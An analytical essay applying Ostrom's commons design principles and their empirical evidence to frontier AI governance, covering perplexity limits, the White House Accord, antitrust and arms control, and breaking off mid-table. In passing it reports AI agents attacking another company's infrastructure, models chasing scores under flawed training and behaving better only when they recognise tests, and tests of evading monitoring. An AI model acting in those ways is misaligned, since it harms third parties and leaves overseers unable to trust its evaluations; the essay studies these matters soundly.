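Ostrom and her colleagues spent years coding case studies to find out which rules successful communities used. Edella Schlager studied 44 groups of inshore fishers around the world. The 33 groups that had rules about who could fish generally dealt with their problems better than the 11 that had none. But those groups used 14 different rules, always in combination, and no single rule was associated with better results. The most common rule, used by 30 groups, required fishers to live nearby.

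Fishery economists would have predicted something else. They most often recommend quotas that fishers can trade, and none of the 33 groups limited how many fish anyone could catch. Nor did any of the 30 traditional fishing societies in a separate study. They regulated where, when and with what equipment people fished. To set a quota, someone has to know roughly how many fish there are, whereas other fishers can easily see a boat in the wrong place. (This doesn't show that quotas would have done worse, since none of these groups tried them.)

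Shui Yan Tang compared 43 irrigation systems. Of those that used land ownership alone to decide who got water, under 40% did well on maintenance and on obeying the rules, compared with over 90% of the rest. The difference may be due to government management rather than the land-ownership rule, because every government-run system in the sample relied on land ownership alone.

The clearest pattern is that systems lacking a whole type of rule tended to perform poorly. The three of Tang's systems that had no rule for allocating water all performed poorly and had a lot of conflict. The seven that did not punish rule-breakers also performed poorly. Across Ostrom's data, no particular rule was reliably associated with success, but systems with no rule about access, or none about harvests, consistently performed poorly.

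### The eight design principles

Particular rules did not explain success, so Ostrom looked for more general features. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she proposed eight design principles that long-lasting institutions shared. Most of the examples below come from *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management* (Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás, 2010).

1. *Clear boundaries.* People know who may use the resource and where it ends. In many village fisheries, keeping outsiders off the fishing grounds is the main way to limit fishing.
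2. *Rules that fit local conditions, and benefits in proportion to contributions.* In Huayncotas, an irrigation system in the Andes, farmers do maintenance in proportion to the land they irrigate.
3. *A say in changing the rules.* In the Nishikanbara district of Japan, groups of water users take part in revising their own day-to-day rules.
4. *Monitoring by people who answer to the users.* At Jylachitti forest in Nepal, households pay two guards and supervise their work. At Dhulikhel forest, also in Nepal, local authorities paid the guards, the users did not supervise them, and people began to take too much.
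5. *Graduated sanctions.* Three communities in the Indian state of Maharashtra had penalties that increased with the offence, but only one strictly applied them. It was the only one to manage its forest well.
6. *Cheap ways to settle conflicts.* Irrigation communities in New Mexico still share water under agreements they reached in local courts more than a century ago.
7. *Freedom to organise.* In the 1990s, projects in West Africa tried to give rural communities control over their resources. They failed partly because the organisers at first ignored the institutions those communities already had.
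8. *Nested organisation*, for resources that belong to a larger system. In many farmer-run irrigation systems, the farmers on each small channel manage it themselves. They send a representative to a committee for the branch canal, which sends one to a committee for the whole system.

The principles are much vaguer than rules. For example, any of Schlager's 14 rules about who could fish might count as a clear boundary. The principles are therefore pattern predictions in Hayek's sense.

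Cases often lack several principles at once. The Dhulikhel authorities had also banned all harvesting, including the leaf litter and fallen twigs that villagers had always collected, so their rules did not fit local conditions. We cannot tell from this case alone whether the ban or the guards did more harm.

### How well the principles sort successes from failures

Cox and colleagues reviewed 91 studies and coded 77 individual cases. They split three of the principles in two, which made 11 features, and recorded whether each case had each feature and whether the community had managed its resource successfully over the long term. Their counts give the following success rates:

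| Feature | Successful cases among those with it | Successful cases among those without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clear who may use the resource | 31 of 39 (79%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
| Clear where the resource ends | 22 of 31 (71%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |
| Rules fit local conditions | 20 of 25 (80%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| Benefits match contributions | 11 of 12 (92%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Users have a say in the rules | 20 of 27 (74%) | 6 of 22 (27%) |
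| Monitors are present | 32 of 42 (76%) | 3 of 21 (14%) |
| Monitors answer to the users | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Graduated sanctions | 13 of 20 (65%) | 4 of 16 (25%) |
| Cheap ways to settle conflicts | 26 of 34 (76%) | 2 of 8 (25%) |
| Freedom to organise | 28 of 41 (68%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Nested organisation | 27 of 40 (68%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

Every feature is associated with success, and the association is statistically significant at the 5% level for all except nested organisation, which narrowly misses it. Few social theories have this much support twenty years after publication.

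However, the coding required a good deal of judgement. Cox and colleagues worked from other researchers' descriptions and accepted their conclusions, and someone who admires a community may look harder for the principles in it. It is mildly reassuring that the 31 studies that never mentioned the principles supported them slightly more (3.97 on a five-point scale) than the 60 that explicitly evaluated them (3.60).

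The selection of cases matters more. Ostrom derived the principles from institutions that had lasted, and researchers are more likely to write about a community that manages its forest well than about one of the many that don't. Cox and colleagues included failures, but about half of their cases were successes, and the real share of successes may be much lower.

Suppose that only 200 of every 1,000 communities succeed, and that the feature "clear who may use the resource" is as common within each group, successes and failures, as it is in the sample. Then about 188 of the 200 successful communities have it (31 of 33 in the sample), and so do about 213 of the 800 failures (8 of 30 in the sample). A community with the feature succeeds 188/(188 + 213) = 47% of the time, instead of 79% as in the sample. A community without it succeeds about 2% of the time, instead of 8%. So if researchers have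 over-sampled successes, meeting the principles predicts success less reliably than the table suggests, but not meeting them predicts failure even more reliably.

### Combinations of principles

Baggio, Barnett and colleagues (2016), in *Explaining success and failure in the commons*, recoded 69 of these cases with teams of three coders. They used a stricter definition of success, which required a healthy resource and no serious problems of conflict or trust. Successful cases had an average of 8.7 of the 11 features, compared with 4.3 for failures.

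The spread around these averages is about 2.6 in both groups. If the numbers roughly follow a bell curve, predicting success for every case with at least seven features would have been right about 80% of the time, compared with 57% for always predicting success. This improvement is useful, but it was calculated from the same cases that supplied the averages.

No single feature was enough for success. Successes and failures differed most clearly in whether rules fit local conditions and whether benefits matched contributions. The importance of other features seemed to depend on the resource. Clear rules about who may use a resource mattered more for resources that move, such as tuna, while monitoring mattered more for forests and irrigation water.

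These finer results are shaky. Only 27 of the 69 cases had information on every feature, and 11 features allow 2¹¹ = 2,048 combinations, so nearly all the combinations are missing from the data. Ostrom made the same argument about the number of possible rules. In addition, 65% of the fishery cases had no information on whether the monitors answered to anyone. Baggio and colleagues' coding also differed enough from the earlier coding that they called for better guidelines.

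Even communities with nearly all the features sometimes fail. According to the paper's text, every case with 10 or 11 features succeeded, but the paper's breakdown by resource shows success rates of 100% for fisheries, 86% for irrigation systems and 83% for forests.

### Predicting cases the model has not seen

A pattern that fits old cases may not fit new ones. The usual test is to build a model on some of the cases and use it to predict the rest. Frey and Rusch (2012) had combined many case studies into a quantitative model of ecological success, and Frey (2020), in *Putting machine learning to use in natural resource management*, compared several methods on 122 irrigation systems and fisheries. The models used 24 factors, such as social capital, the size of the resource and users' opportunities to participate. Frey built them on 80% of the cases and tested them on the other 20%, measuring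 accuracy as

R² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

where *y* is a community's actual success, *ŷ* is the prediction and *ȳ* is the average. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that always predicts the average scores 0.

| Method | Median R² on cases used to build the model | Median R² on other cases |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| Simple neural network | 0.96 | 0.58 |
| Deep neural network | 0.99 | 0.68 |
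| Gradient boosting (many small decision trees) | 0.99 | 0.69 |

An R² of 0.68 means the typical prediction error is about 43% smaller than from always guessing the average. With linear regression, it is only about 15% smaller. The more flexible methods predict better, which suggests that the factors interact, as Ostrom thought.

The scores probably overstate how well the models predict. Frey tried 5,000 versions of each method and reported the best 100, and the test set contained only about 24 cases, so some versions may have done well by luck. Even among these 100, the deep neural networks' scores ranged from 0.33 to 0.89.

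*The Problem of Institutional Fit* (Epstein, Apetrei and colleagues, 2024) reports a newer test on 176 forests that communities use. The model predicted whether the users had made all the main rules themselves. It was right for 71% of the cases not used to build it, but 64% of the groups had made their own rules, so always answering "yes" would have been right almost as often. The model also predicted whether the forest was in good condition, only for the 112 groups that had made their own rules, and was right 75% of the time. In the full sample, 57% of forests were in good condition, so this is probably a larger improvement over guessing.

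The conditions that favoured local rule-making differed from those that favoured its success, so even a perfect prediction of where communities would make their own rules would be a poor guide to where those rules would work. Groups were more likely to make their own rules if they had fewer than 100 households and a forest smaller than 250 hectares. Among groups that made their own rules, the forest was more likely to be healthy if the group had more than 100 households and more than 200 hectares of forest, and depended strongly on the forest for its livelihood.

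Epstein and colleagues also describe two recent tests of how the principles' value depends on the setting. In South India, the principles were more likely to help small irrigation communities whose reservoirs were small for the number of users. At lakes in Wisconsin, graduated sanctions mattered more where an invasive species could easily establish itself. Results like these make the theory more precise, but they also mean that each prediction rests on fewer comparable cases.

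Accurate predictions do not show which factors produce success. *Multiple method modelling reveals lack of robustness in natural resource management research* applied several statistical methods to the same 263 irrigation cases from Nepal. The methods identified some of the same important factors but differed substantially on others. This disagreement is a problem for someone deciding what to change about a canal, who needs to know which factors matter, but not for someone who only wants to predict which canals will fail.

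### Do the institutions cause the success?

Research on forest guards shows that a correlation can mislead. In a study of 279 village forests in the Kumaon region of India, the number of months a village hired a guard was the best predictor of its forest's condition. A later study of 95 community forests in India found the opposite, that forests with guards were in worse condition. According to that study, villagers were hiring guards because their forests were already in trouble. A forecaster who assumed that the guards were causing the damage would have advised villages to dismiss them.

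A positive correlation can mislead in the same way. Villagers who trust one another may find it easy both to hire a guard and to leave young trees alone. Their forest would then do well with or without the guard, and a village without that trust would gain little by hiring one. All the tests of the principles so far are open to this objection.

If the same favourable conditions produced both local rules and healthy forests, the two should have appeared in similar places. Epstein and colleagues found that they tended not to, which weakens the simplest version of this explanation. But large forests may do better under almost any institution, as the paper acknowledges, and the data contain no direct measure of trust.

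Experiments avoid the problem because researchers, not villagers, decide who gets the institution. Slough and colleagues (2021), in *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, coordinated randomised trials in six countries. They introduced monitoring by community members in 400 communities and compared these with 347 others. Most of the 400 monitored regularly during the year. Across the six trials, monitoring modestly reduced use of the resource and modestly increased users' satisfaction and knowledge.

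So monitoring does seem to help, even when outsiders introduce it. This is the best evidence that a design principle causes success rather than just accompanying it. But the effects are modest compared with the case studies, where 76% of communities with monitors succeeded and only 14% of those without. Part of the difference may be that a year is too short to save a forest, and that monitoring works better alongside the other principles. The rest is probably because communities that set up monitoring on their own were already more likely to succeed. DellaVigna and Linos similarly found that nudges run by governments had smaller effects than those in published studies.

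Nobody has tested the other principles in coordinated trials of this kind. Some would be hard to test because, although researchers can pay for training in monitoring, they can't easily assign a village a century-old water agreement.

### Which forecasts the evidence supports

Research on shared resources comes closest to predicting whether a policy will help or harm. Where no rule limits who may use a resource, adding one will probably help, and so will monitors who answer to the users. The evidence for monitoring comes from experiments, while the case for limiting who may use a resource rests on a strong correlation and on Hardin's own logic, since users have little reason to hold back if newcomers can take whatever they leave.

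The evidence supports only a crude ranking of options. An adviser can say that some boundary is better than none, but has no basis for choosing among the 14 rules used by the fishers Schlager studied, because none did reliably better than the rest. The fishers know more than the adviser about which rule would suit their coast.

Research on shared resources mostly cannot predict precisely how large a rule's effect will be. Frey's models estimate how well a community is doing from all of its characteristics together, not how much better it would do if one of them changed. The monitoring trials do measure the effect of a change, but only the average effect of one institution over about a year.

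Researchers are good at identifying arrangements that are likely to fail, such as a fishery open to everyone or a canal where nobody is punished for stealing water. But they cannot rule out failure in arrangements that avoid the known causes. About one in six or seven of the irrigation systems and forests with at least 10 of the 11 features still failed.

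## Which findings on shared resources hold for frontier AI

Ostrom derived her design principles from common-pool resources, such as coastal fish stocks that can run out. Other kinds of goods need other remedies, so it matters what AI companies share, which is less obvious than what fishers share.

### What AI companies share

The main resources in AI fall into all four of Ostrom's groups of goods. (Economists also call toll goods "club goods".)

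| Resource | Easy to keep people out? | Does use leave less for others? | Kind of good | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text on the open web | No | No | Public good | Pay people to produce and maintain it |
| Computing power | Yes | Yes | Private good | Buying and selling, with controls on dangerous sales |
| Closed model weights | Yes | No | Toll good | Rules about who gets access and on what terms |
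| Open model weights | No | No | Public good, or a public harm | Public funding, or a decision before release |
| Published safety methods | No | No | Public good | Subsidies, or a duty to publish |
| Society's capacity to absorb risk | No | Yes | Common-pool resource | Limits on use |

Some of these labels depend on what companies decide. A model's weights are a toll good while they stay on the developer's servers, and permanently become a public good once the developer or a thief publishes them. Safety knowledge can also be either a public good or a toll good. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes methods that any developer can copy, such as having novices simulate the main steps of a biological attack with and without a model's help. But only members of Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a consortium that looks for security flaws in critical infrastructure,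 get access to the model Mythos Preview, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

A policy that works for one kind of good can do harm when applied to another. Limiting how many companies may use a published safety test would conserve nothing and leave more models untested. The usual problem with public goods is that too few people pay for them. *Global risk the wildfire in the commons* (2015) describes risk reduction as a global public good that we should expect to be undersupplied, especially where a single group can develop a technology with worldwide effects.

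Only society's capacity to absorb risk is a common-pool resource. Suppose that each week defenders can repair 100 serious software flaws and each new model lets attackers find 30. Defenders can cope with three such models, but a fourth leaves 20 flaws a week unrepaired, and it makes little sense to blame only the fourth model's developer. The capacity can recover, as a fishery does, when defenders catch up. Unlike fishers, developers have no past catches to help them estimate how much is left.

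*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses the word "commons" more broadly, to cover all five of its categories of AI resources (data, computing power, models, knowledge and energy). Copying a dataset does not diminish it, but documenting, hosting and maintaining it uses up people's time. This description fits the BigScience workshop well, since its volunteers and researchers produced openly licensed language models on publicly funded supercomputers. It is little help in judging risk, because a perfectly maintained open model can still be dangerous.

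### From villages to the planet

Stern (2011), in *Design principles for global commons*, asked how well Ostrom's principles apply to global resources such as the climate and to the risks of new technologies. Paul Stern identified six traits that local commons tend to share and global ones lack. Frontier AI falls somewhere in between:

| Trait | Local commons | Global commons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
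| Scale | A forest or watershed | The planet | Development in a few places, effects everywhere |
| Number of users | Tens to a few thousand | Millions or billions | A handful of leading developers |
| Awareness | People take the resource deliberately | Damage is a by-product that people barely notice | Risk is a by-product, but developers know about it |
| Interests | Users bear the damage | Much of the damage falls on others | Much of the damage falls on others |
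| Culture and institutions | Shared | Very different | Shared among American developers, but not with Chinese ones |
| Learning from experience | Feasible | Difficult | Feasible for small failures |

The data centres that train frontier models have owners and addresses, so a regulator can find them more easily than it can find every source of carbon dioxide. It can therefore govern development locally, but the harm from a mistake may fall on people outside its jurisdiction.

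Frontier AI most resembles a fishing village in its small number of developers, who can reach one another faster than any climate negotiator could reach the main polluters. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called for an antitrust waiver that would let rival companies discuss slowing down together. Within hours, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had backed versions of the idea, according to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026).

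AI developers are also more aware of the risks they create than users of most global commons are. They study the dangers of their own models and publish warnings about them, whereas a driver does not see the connection between a journey and a melting glacier. Knowing about the risk does not remove their incentive to build, because they still want a capable model and the risk is an unwanted side effect.

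Conflicting interests are a more serious problem, and cooperation among developers solves only part of it. Suppose a release earns its developer *b* and causes expected damage *d*. There are *n* developers, who together bear a share *f* of the damage, split equally. (This ignores the benefits to users.) A developer acting alone releases the model if

*b* > *fd*/*n*

while developers who have agreed to protect their joint interests allow the release if

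*b* > *fd*

In a village where users bear all the damage, *f* is 1. Suppose instead that five AI developers equally share a tenth of the damage, so *f* is 0.1, and that a release earns €100 million. A developer acting alone would go ahead unless the expected damage exceeded €5 billion. A perfect agreement among the five would lower that limit to €1 billion. This would prevent the worst releases but still allow one expected to do €300 million of damage, three times what the developer would earn. If courts made the five pay for half the damage, the limit under the agreement would fall to €200 million. Self-governance of the kind Ostrom studied works better here if outsiders can make the developers bear more of the damage.

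American developers share a legal system and hire from the same pool of researchers, but Chinese developers work under a different government, which makes it harder for the two groups to agree on rules or even on what the danger is. Stern thought such differences hinder a common understanding of global resources.

Stern gives four obstacles to learning: some damage is irreversible, the systems are hard to understand, they change in ways that make past experience misleading, and there is only one planet to learn from. AI developers can learn from small failures. OpenAI, for example, paused part of its training after its agents attacked Hugging Face's infrastructure in July 2026 (Holland & Knight, *AI Pacing Agreements*). But that experience came from models the company has since replaced.

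A large AI failure might come without smaller failures to learn from first. Wiener (2016), in *The tragedy of the uncommons*, distinguishes ordinary commons problems, which societies can learn to solve through experience, from rare catastrophes, which people tend to misjudge and neglect. A village that overfishes for two seasons gets a warning and usually a second chance, but AI developers cannot count on either if the first serious failure is a pandemic.

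Communities that maintain open software are closer to Ostrom's cases. P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons* reproduces an analysis by David Rozas and colleagues, who applied Stern's traits to projects such as Wikipedia, Firefox and Drupal. They dropped the problem of depletion, since copying software uses nothing up, and the problem of learning, since these communities have developed ways to pass on good practices. The problems of conflicting interests and cultural differences still applied. The same is probably true within groups that maintain open AI models. Garrido-Merchán lists free-riding, a shortage of computing power and "openwashing" among their main difficulties. Openwashing is when a company calls a model open but withholds much of what others would need.

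### Which principles transfer

Stern judged that six of the eight principles work for global resources and technological risks. He thought that fitting rules to conditions might also work, but that defining boundaries does not. He reworded several of the principles to say that participation should include people affected by a resource as well as its users, that monitors should be independent of the users, and that higher authorities should actively help local ones instead of just leaving them alone.

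These verdicts have much less evidence behind them than the original principles, which Cox and colleagues checked against 77 cases. Stern notes that there are too few successful global commons to derive principles from. The verdicts below for frontier AI are likewise judgements about whether the reason for each principle still applies.

| Principle | Verdict | Reason | Current example |
|---|---|---|---|
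| Clear boundaries | Transfers if changed for users; does not transfer for the resource | Officials can list the leading developers, but risk has no border | Six companies signed the White House Accord |
| Rules that fit conditions, benefits that match contributions | Transfers if changed | Conditions change with each generation of models | Rules based on pretraining miss gains from reasoning |
| A say in the rules | Transfers if changed | People at risk need a say as well as developers | The Accord's signatories meet to set standards |
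| Accountable monitors | Transfers if changed | Monitors must answer to outsiders too | Evaluators depend on access that companies grant |
| Graduated sanctions | Transfers if changed | The first catastrophic breach may be too late to punish | The June order went straight to a cut-off |
| Cheap ways to settle conflicts | Transfers | A few companies can resolve disputes quickly if they have a forum | OpenAI and Anthropic dispute the measure in public essays |
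| Freedom to organise | Transfers if changed | An agreement to protect the public can also restrict competition | A lawsuit alleges an illegal slowdown |
| Nested organisation | Transfers if changed | Lower levels can pass their costs to others | Anthropic's draft bill would override many state laws |

Stern's pessimism about boundaries seems too strong for AI. Cox and colleagues found that clarity about who may use a resource separated successes from failures better than clarity about where the resource ends, and for AI, officials can define the users even if they can't define the resource. Defining the users well is still difficult. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump presented on 29 September 2026, has six signatories: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Microsoft's chief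 executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). DeepSeek and other Chinese developers are not signatories either.

A compute threshold would define the group without relying on signatures, but it might miss some of the most important models. Kaplan has disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家). An American rule set at 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore miss most of a leading company's releases. Caputo (2025) had warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that governments were basing laws on the assumption that progress comes from larger pretraining runs just as companies were turning to other methods.

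Graduated sanctions need a redesign for frontier AI. A fisher who breaks a rule for the first time might pay a small fine, because one boat does limited damage. AI rules could instead punish lapses that come before a disaster, such as a late incident report or a skipped audit. Penalties could then rise from a public notice to compulsory audits to a halt in training. The June order had no such scale of penalties, and the one it imposed fell on every user.

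Of the principles, freedom to organise faces the most immediate legal difficulty. Fishers who agree to catch less are protecting the fishery, but competition law treats an agreement between companies to produce less as a classic offence. Holland & Knight warns that courts could see an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction of output under the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, and that an existing statute on joint research gives only partial protection. By 21 September, nine days after Amodei's essay, ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) had reported a lawsuit claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow development, possibly at the expense of paying subscribers.

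American law makes it fairly safe for companies to share safety knowledge, which is a public good, but risky for them to agree on limits for a common-pool resource. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement that lets companies exchange technical information about cyber threats, and suggests it as a model for sharing safety knowledge. That statement does not settle whether AI companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

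Officials have reasons to be wary of an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." A company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market. Letting outsiders inspect the agreement would reduce this danger, as would barring discussion of prices and customers.

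Nesting has a similar drawback. Stern points out that lower-level authorities may protect themselves by passing damage to others, so restricting their autonomy on some matters can help. A state that hosts an AI company might pass damage to others by adopting weak safety rules. But a higher authority can also replace good local rules with weaker ones. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz judges that a draft federal bill from Anthropic was not clearly better than no bill, given how much state law it would have overridden.

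Stern added four principles: invest in science, combine scientific analysis with wide public discussion, plan for institutions to change, and use several types of institution. The reason for the second applies strongly to AI. When knowledge is uncertain, people who profit from a resource are tempted to act on the most optimistic estimate, and they may also control much of the research. AI companies hold most of the data about their own models, as the dispute over capability limits shows.

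### A limit that depends on predicting text

On 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed two principles for shared standards in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first would limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, though the limits could change as safety methods improve and people become more capable. The second would have developers show that their safeguards are sufficient before their models pass each of a series of capability thresholds. The safeguards for the first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what a model does.

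The case for common limits is the same as for limits on fishing. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, losing ground to competitors without knowing whether they had comparable standards. If all the companies had to meet the same standard, a cautious company would no longer be at a disadvantage.

As a yardstick, OpenAI favours perplexity alongside other evaluations. A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens

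log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki gives a loss (lower is better) of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability the models gave to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70, which would correspond to a probability of about 50%.

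Pachocki's main argument is that surprising new abilities come from better pretraining, while ordinary benchmarks soon become too easy to be useful for tracking progress. AI systems might also start making discoveries about pretraining in rapid succession as soon as 2027, faster than researchers learn to monitor the resulting models. A limit on perplexity would hold developers back until researchers could monitor those models.

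But Pachocki does not know which abilities will appear at the next level, and says nobody could have been sure beforehand which would appear at earlier levels. This is Popper's problem again, and it makes it hard to judge in advance whether any particular limit is safe.

Kaplan replied on 4 December with Anthropic's own figures and an objection drawn partly from OpenAI's models. IT之家 gives these numbers, in which the ability score comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks:

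| Model | Log-perplexity | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. The difference comes mostly from reinforcement learning, which can greatly improve a model without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern, with almost equal perplexity but scores of 130, 133 and 140.

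All these examples date from 2024 and 2025, when pretraining was improving slowly. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's perplexity figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but have improved a lot since GPT-5.3. Perplexity may therefore be more informative over the next few years than it was in 2024 and 2025. This strengthens Pachocki's case for publishing it more than the case for a binding limit based on it, because a limit would give companies a new reason to seek gains that perplexity doesn't measure.

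That could make models more dangerous as well as harder to measure. Kaplan warns that flawed reinforcement learning can teach a model to chase scores or pursue the wrong goals. In Anthropic's automated tests, models with more pretraining have shown less misaligned behaviour, with scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. But models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so the lower scores may partly reflect models behaving better only during tests.

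Log-perplexity would also be hard to compare between companies. If one company's tokens are 25% longer than another's, equally good predictions of the same text give a 25% higher log-perplexity, because the same total is divided by fewer tokens. A model at 0.76 would then appear to be at 0.95, worse than GPT-4. Dividing by the number of characters would fix this, but companies would still be testing on different texts. Pachocki expects developers to find comparable measures if they agree to be open. Near the unknown lower limit of perplexity, small improvements may also correspond to large gains in ability, so thresholds would have to be closer together.

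The fishing groups that Schlager studied avoided this kind of problem by using rules whose violations were easy for others to see, instead of catch quotas. A perplexity limit resembles a quota. Some of the alternatives Kaplan prefers are closer to the fishers' rules, such as auditors who work inside the company and a waiting period before it uses a new model to develop the next one. It is easier for an auditor to check a date than an intelligence score. Kaplan also proposes benchmarking finished models and testing whether they can evade monitoring, but these measures have some of the same weaknesses as perplexity.

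### Who checks, and who can punish

In its statement proposing limits on superintelligence, OpenAI does not name a monitor or a penalty for breaking them. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the statement also leaves open how to enforce the limits and what role governments would play. Outsiders cannot check OpenAI's published perplexity figures either, because OpenAI calculated them on its own internal code.

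Anthropic's alternatives have the same weakness for now. *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (Infobae, 2026) describes three measures the company published in September. Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, monitoring systems blocked about one in 47,000 of its agents' decisions, and safety work received 6% of research computing power in one week of July. The last figure could support a rule that each company devote a minimum share of its research computing power to safety, much as irrigators must contribute a certain amount of maintenance. But companies would have to agree on what counts as safety work, and an outside party would have to measure it.

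The White House Accord goes further on monitoring than OpenAI's proposal. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an independent outside auditor and a board committee that receives the reports. As written, this satisfies much of the fourth principle, but the auditor reports to the company's board, people outside the company have no right to see the results, and there is no penalty. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

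Reputation can sometimes replace a formal penalty. Stern cites research suggesting that companies follow costly environmental agreements to protect their standing with customers and competitors. Reputation works only if outsiders learn about breaches, so it depends on the monitoring that OpenAI's proposal leaves out. In the case studies that Cox and colleagues reviewed, communities without monitors rarely succeeded. AI companies differ from those communities, but a proposal without monitors gives them little assurance that their rivals are holding back. Amodei wants legislation, which could supply both inspections and penalties.

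### The case for arms control instead

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested stronger enforcement through an international authority like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new authority would inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. The proposal also mentioned limiting how much frontier capability could grow each year.

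The comparison with nuclear weapons rests on an argument about states:

1. Governments increasingly treat frontier AI as vital to national security.
2. A government that competes for security cares about its lead over rivals as well as about the total risk.
3. No higher authority can reliably punish the United States or China for breaking an agreement.
4. Therefore an agreement between them will last only if each can detect cheating before it becomes decisive.

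The second premise marks the main difference from a commons. A fisher benefits when a neighbour catches less, because more fish remain, but a government may see a rival's restraint as a chance to get ahead. A shared capability limit also affects the leader first, whereas everyone has to stop cutting on the same day when a village closes its forest. If Chinese models trail by three to seven months, a fixed limit would stop American companies for that long while Chinese companies caught up, and the American lead would be gone.

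*Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that local and international commons problems have a similar underlying logic, so similar principles help cooperation succeed in both. Stern adds that negotiators of international agreements already rely on self-governance because there is no world government. Arms control also uses monitoring and rules that the parties make for themselves. It differs from commons governance mainly in how much trust it requires and in whether an outside party can enforce the agreement.

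Arms control is the better comparison for relations between the United States and China. It fits OpenAI and Anthropic less well, because the same courts and regulators can bind both companies and each could benefit from a rule that stops the other from cutting corners. An agreement among American companies would still be fragile if their government thought the agreement was helping China.

Verification is also a problem for arms control, and a worse one for AI. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could count missiles and confirm their destruction. Inspectors could count AI chips too, and in 2023 OpenAI suggested tracking computing power and energy use. But the same chips can serve customers one month and train a dangerous model the next. Horinger, with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s, could perform 10²⁶ operations in roughly five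 weeks if each H100-equivalent sustained 40% of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models needed fewer operations than that. Inspectors would therefore have to see what the chips were doing, which a government would be reluctant to allow at a site that also did military work.

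## Choosing a policy without a reliable forecast

A government that negotiates a limit on AI or passes its own law has to choose before it knows how fast models will improve or whether a dangerous one will show warning signs. Decision theorists have several rules for such choices, but the rules often lead to different policies. An invented example helps show why.

### Three rules and one table

Suppose a government has three options. It can require a licence for every frontier model now. It can require developers only to report incidents and test results, and set a trigger, an observable event fixed in advance that brings licensing into force. Or it can have no rule. AI progress may turn out to be slow, fast with warning (small incidents come before any large one), or fast without warning. The payoffs measure how good the result is for society:

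| Policy | Slow progress | Fast, with warning | Fast, without warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence now | 40 | 60 | 50 |
| Reporting duty with a trigger | 80 | 70 | 20 |
| No rule | 100 | 10 | 0 |

If progress is slow, requiring a licence is mostly a hindrance. The trigger works well if there is a warning, because licensing then starts in time, but it works badly without one.

To find a policy's expected value, one multiplies each payoff by the probability of its future and adds the results. The best policy then depends on the probabilities:

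| Probabilities (slow, with warning, without) | Licence now | Trigger | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 43 | 73 | **81** |
| One third each | 50 | **57** | 37 |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | **50** | 42 | 22 |

People can agree on the policy without agreeing on the probabilities, though. If the two fast futures are equally likely, the trigger has the highest expected value whenever the chance of slow progress is between 20% and 67%. An official who puts that chance at 25% and one who puts it at 65% would both have reason to choose the trigger.

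Maximin requires no probabilities. It selects the policy with the highest worst payoff, which here is the licence, at 40, compared with 20 for the trigger and 0 for no rule. Its weakness is that it ignores every other number in the table. If the licence's payoffs were 21 in all three futures, an official following maximin would still choose it over the trigger, whose payoffs are 80, 70 and 20.

Minimax regret is less gloomy. A policy's regret in a given future is the gap between its payoff and the best payoff that any available policy would have achieved there:

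| Policy | Slow progress | Fast, with warning | Fast, without warning | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
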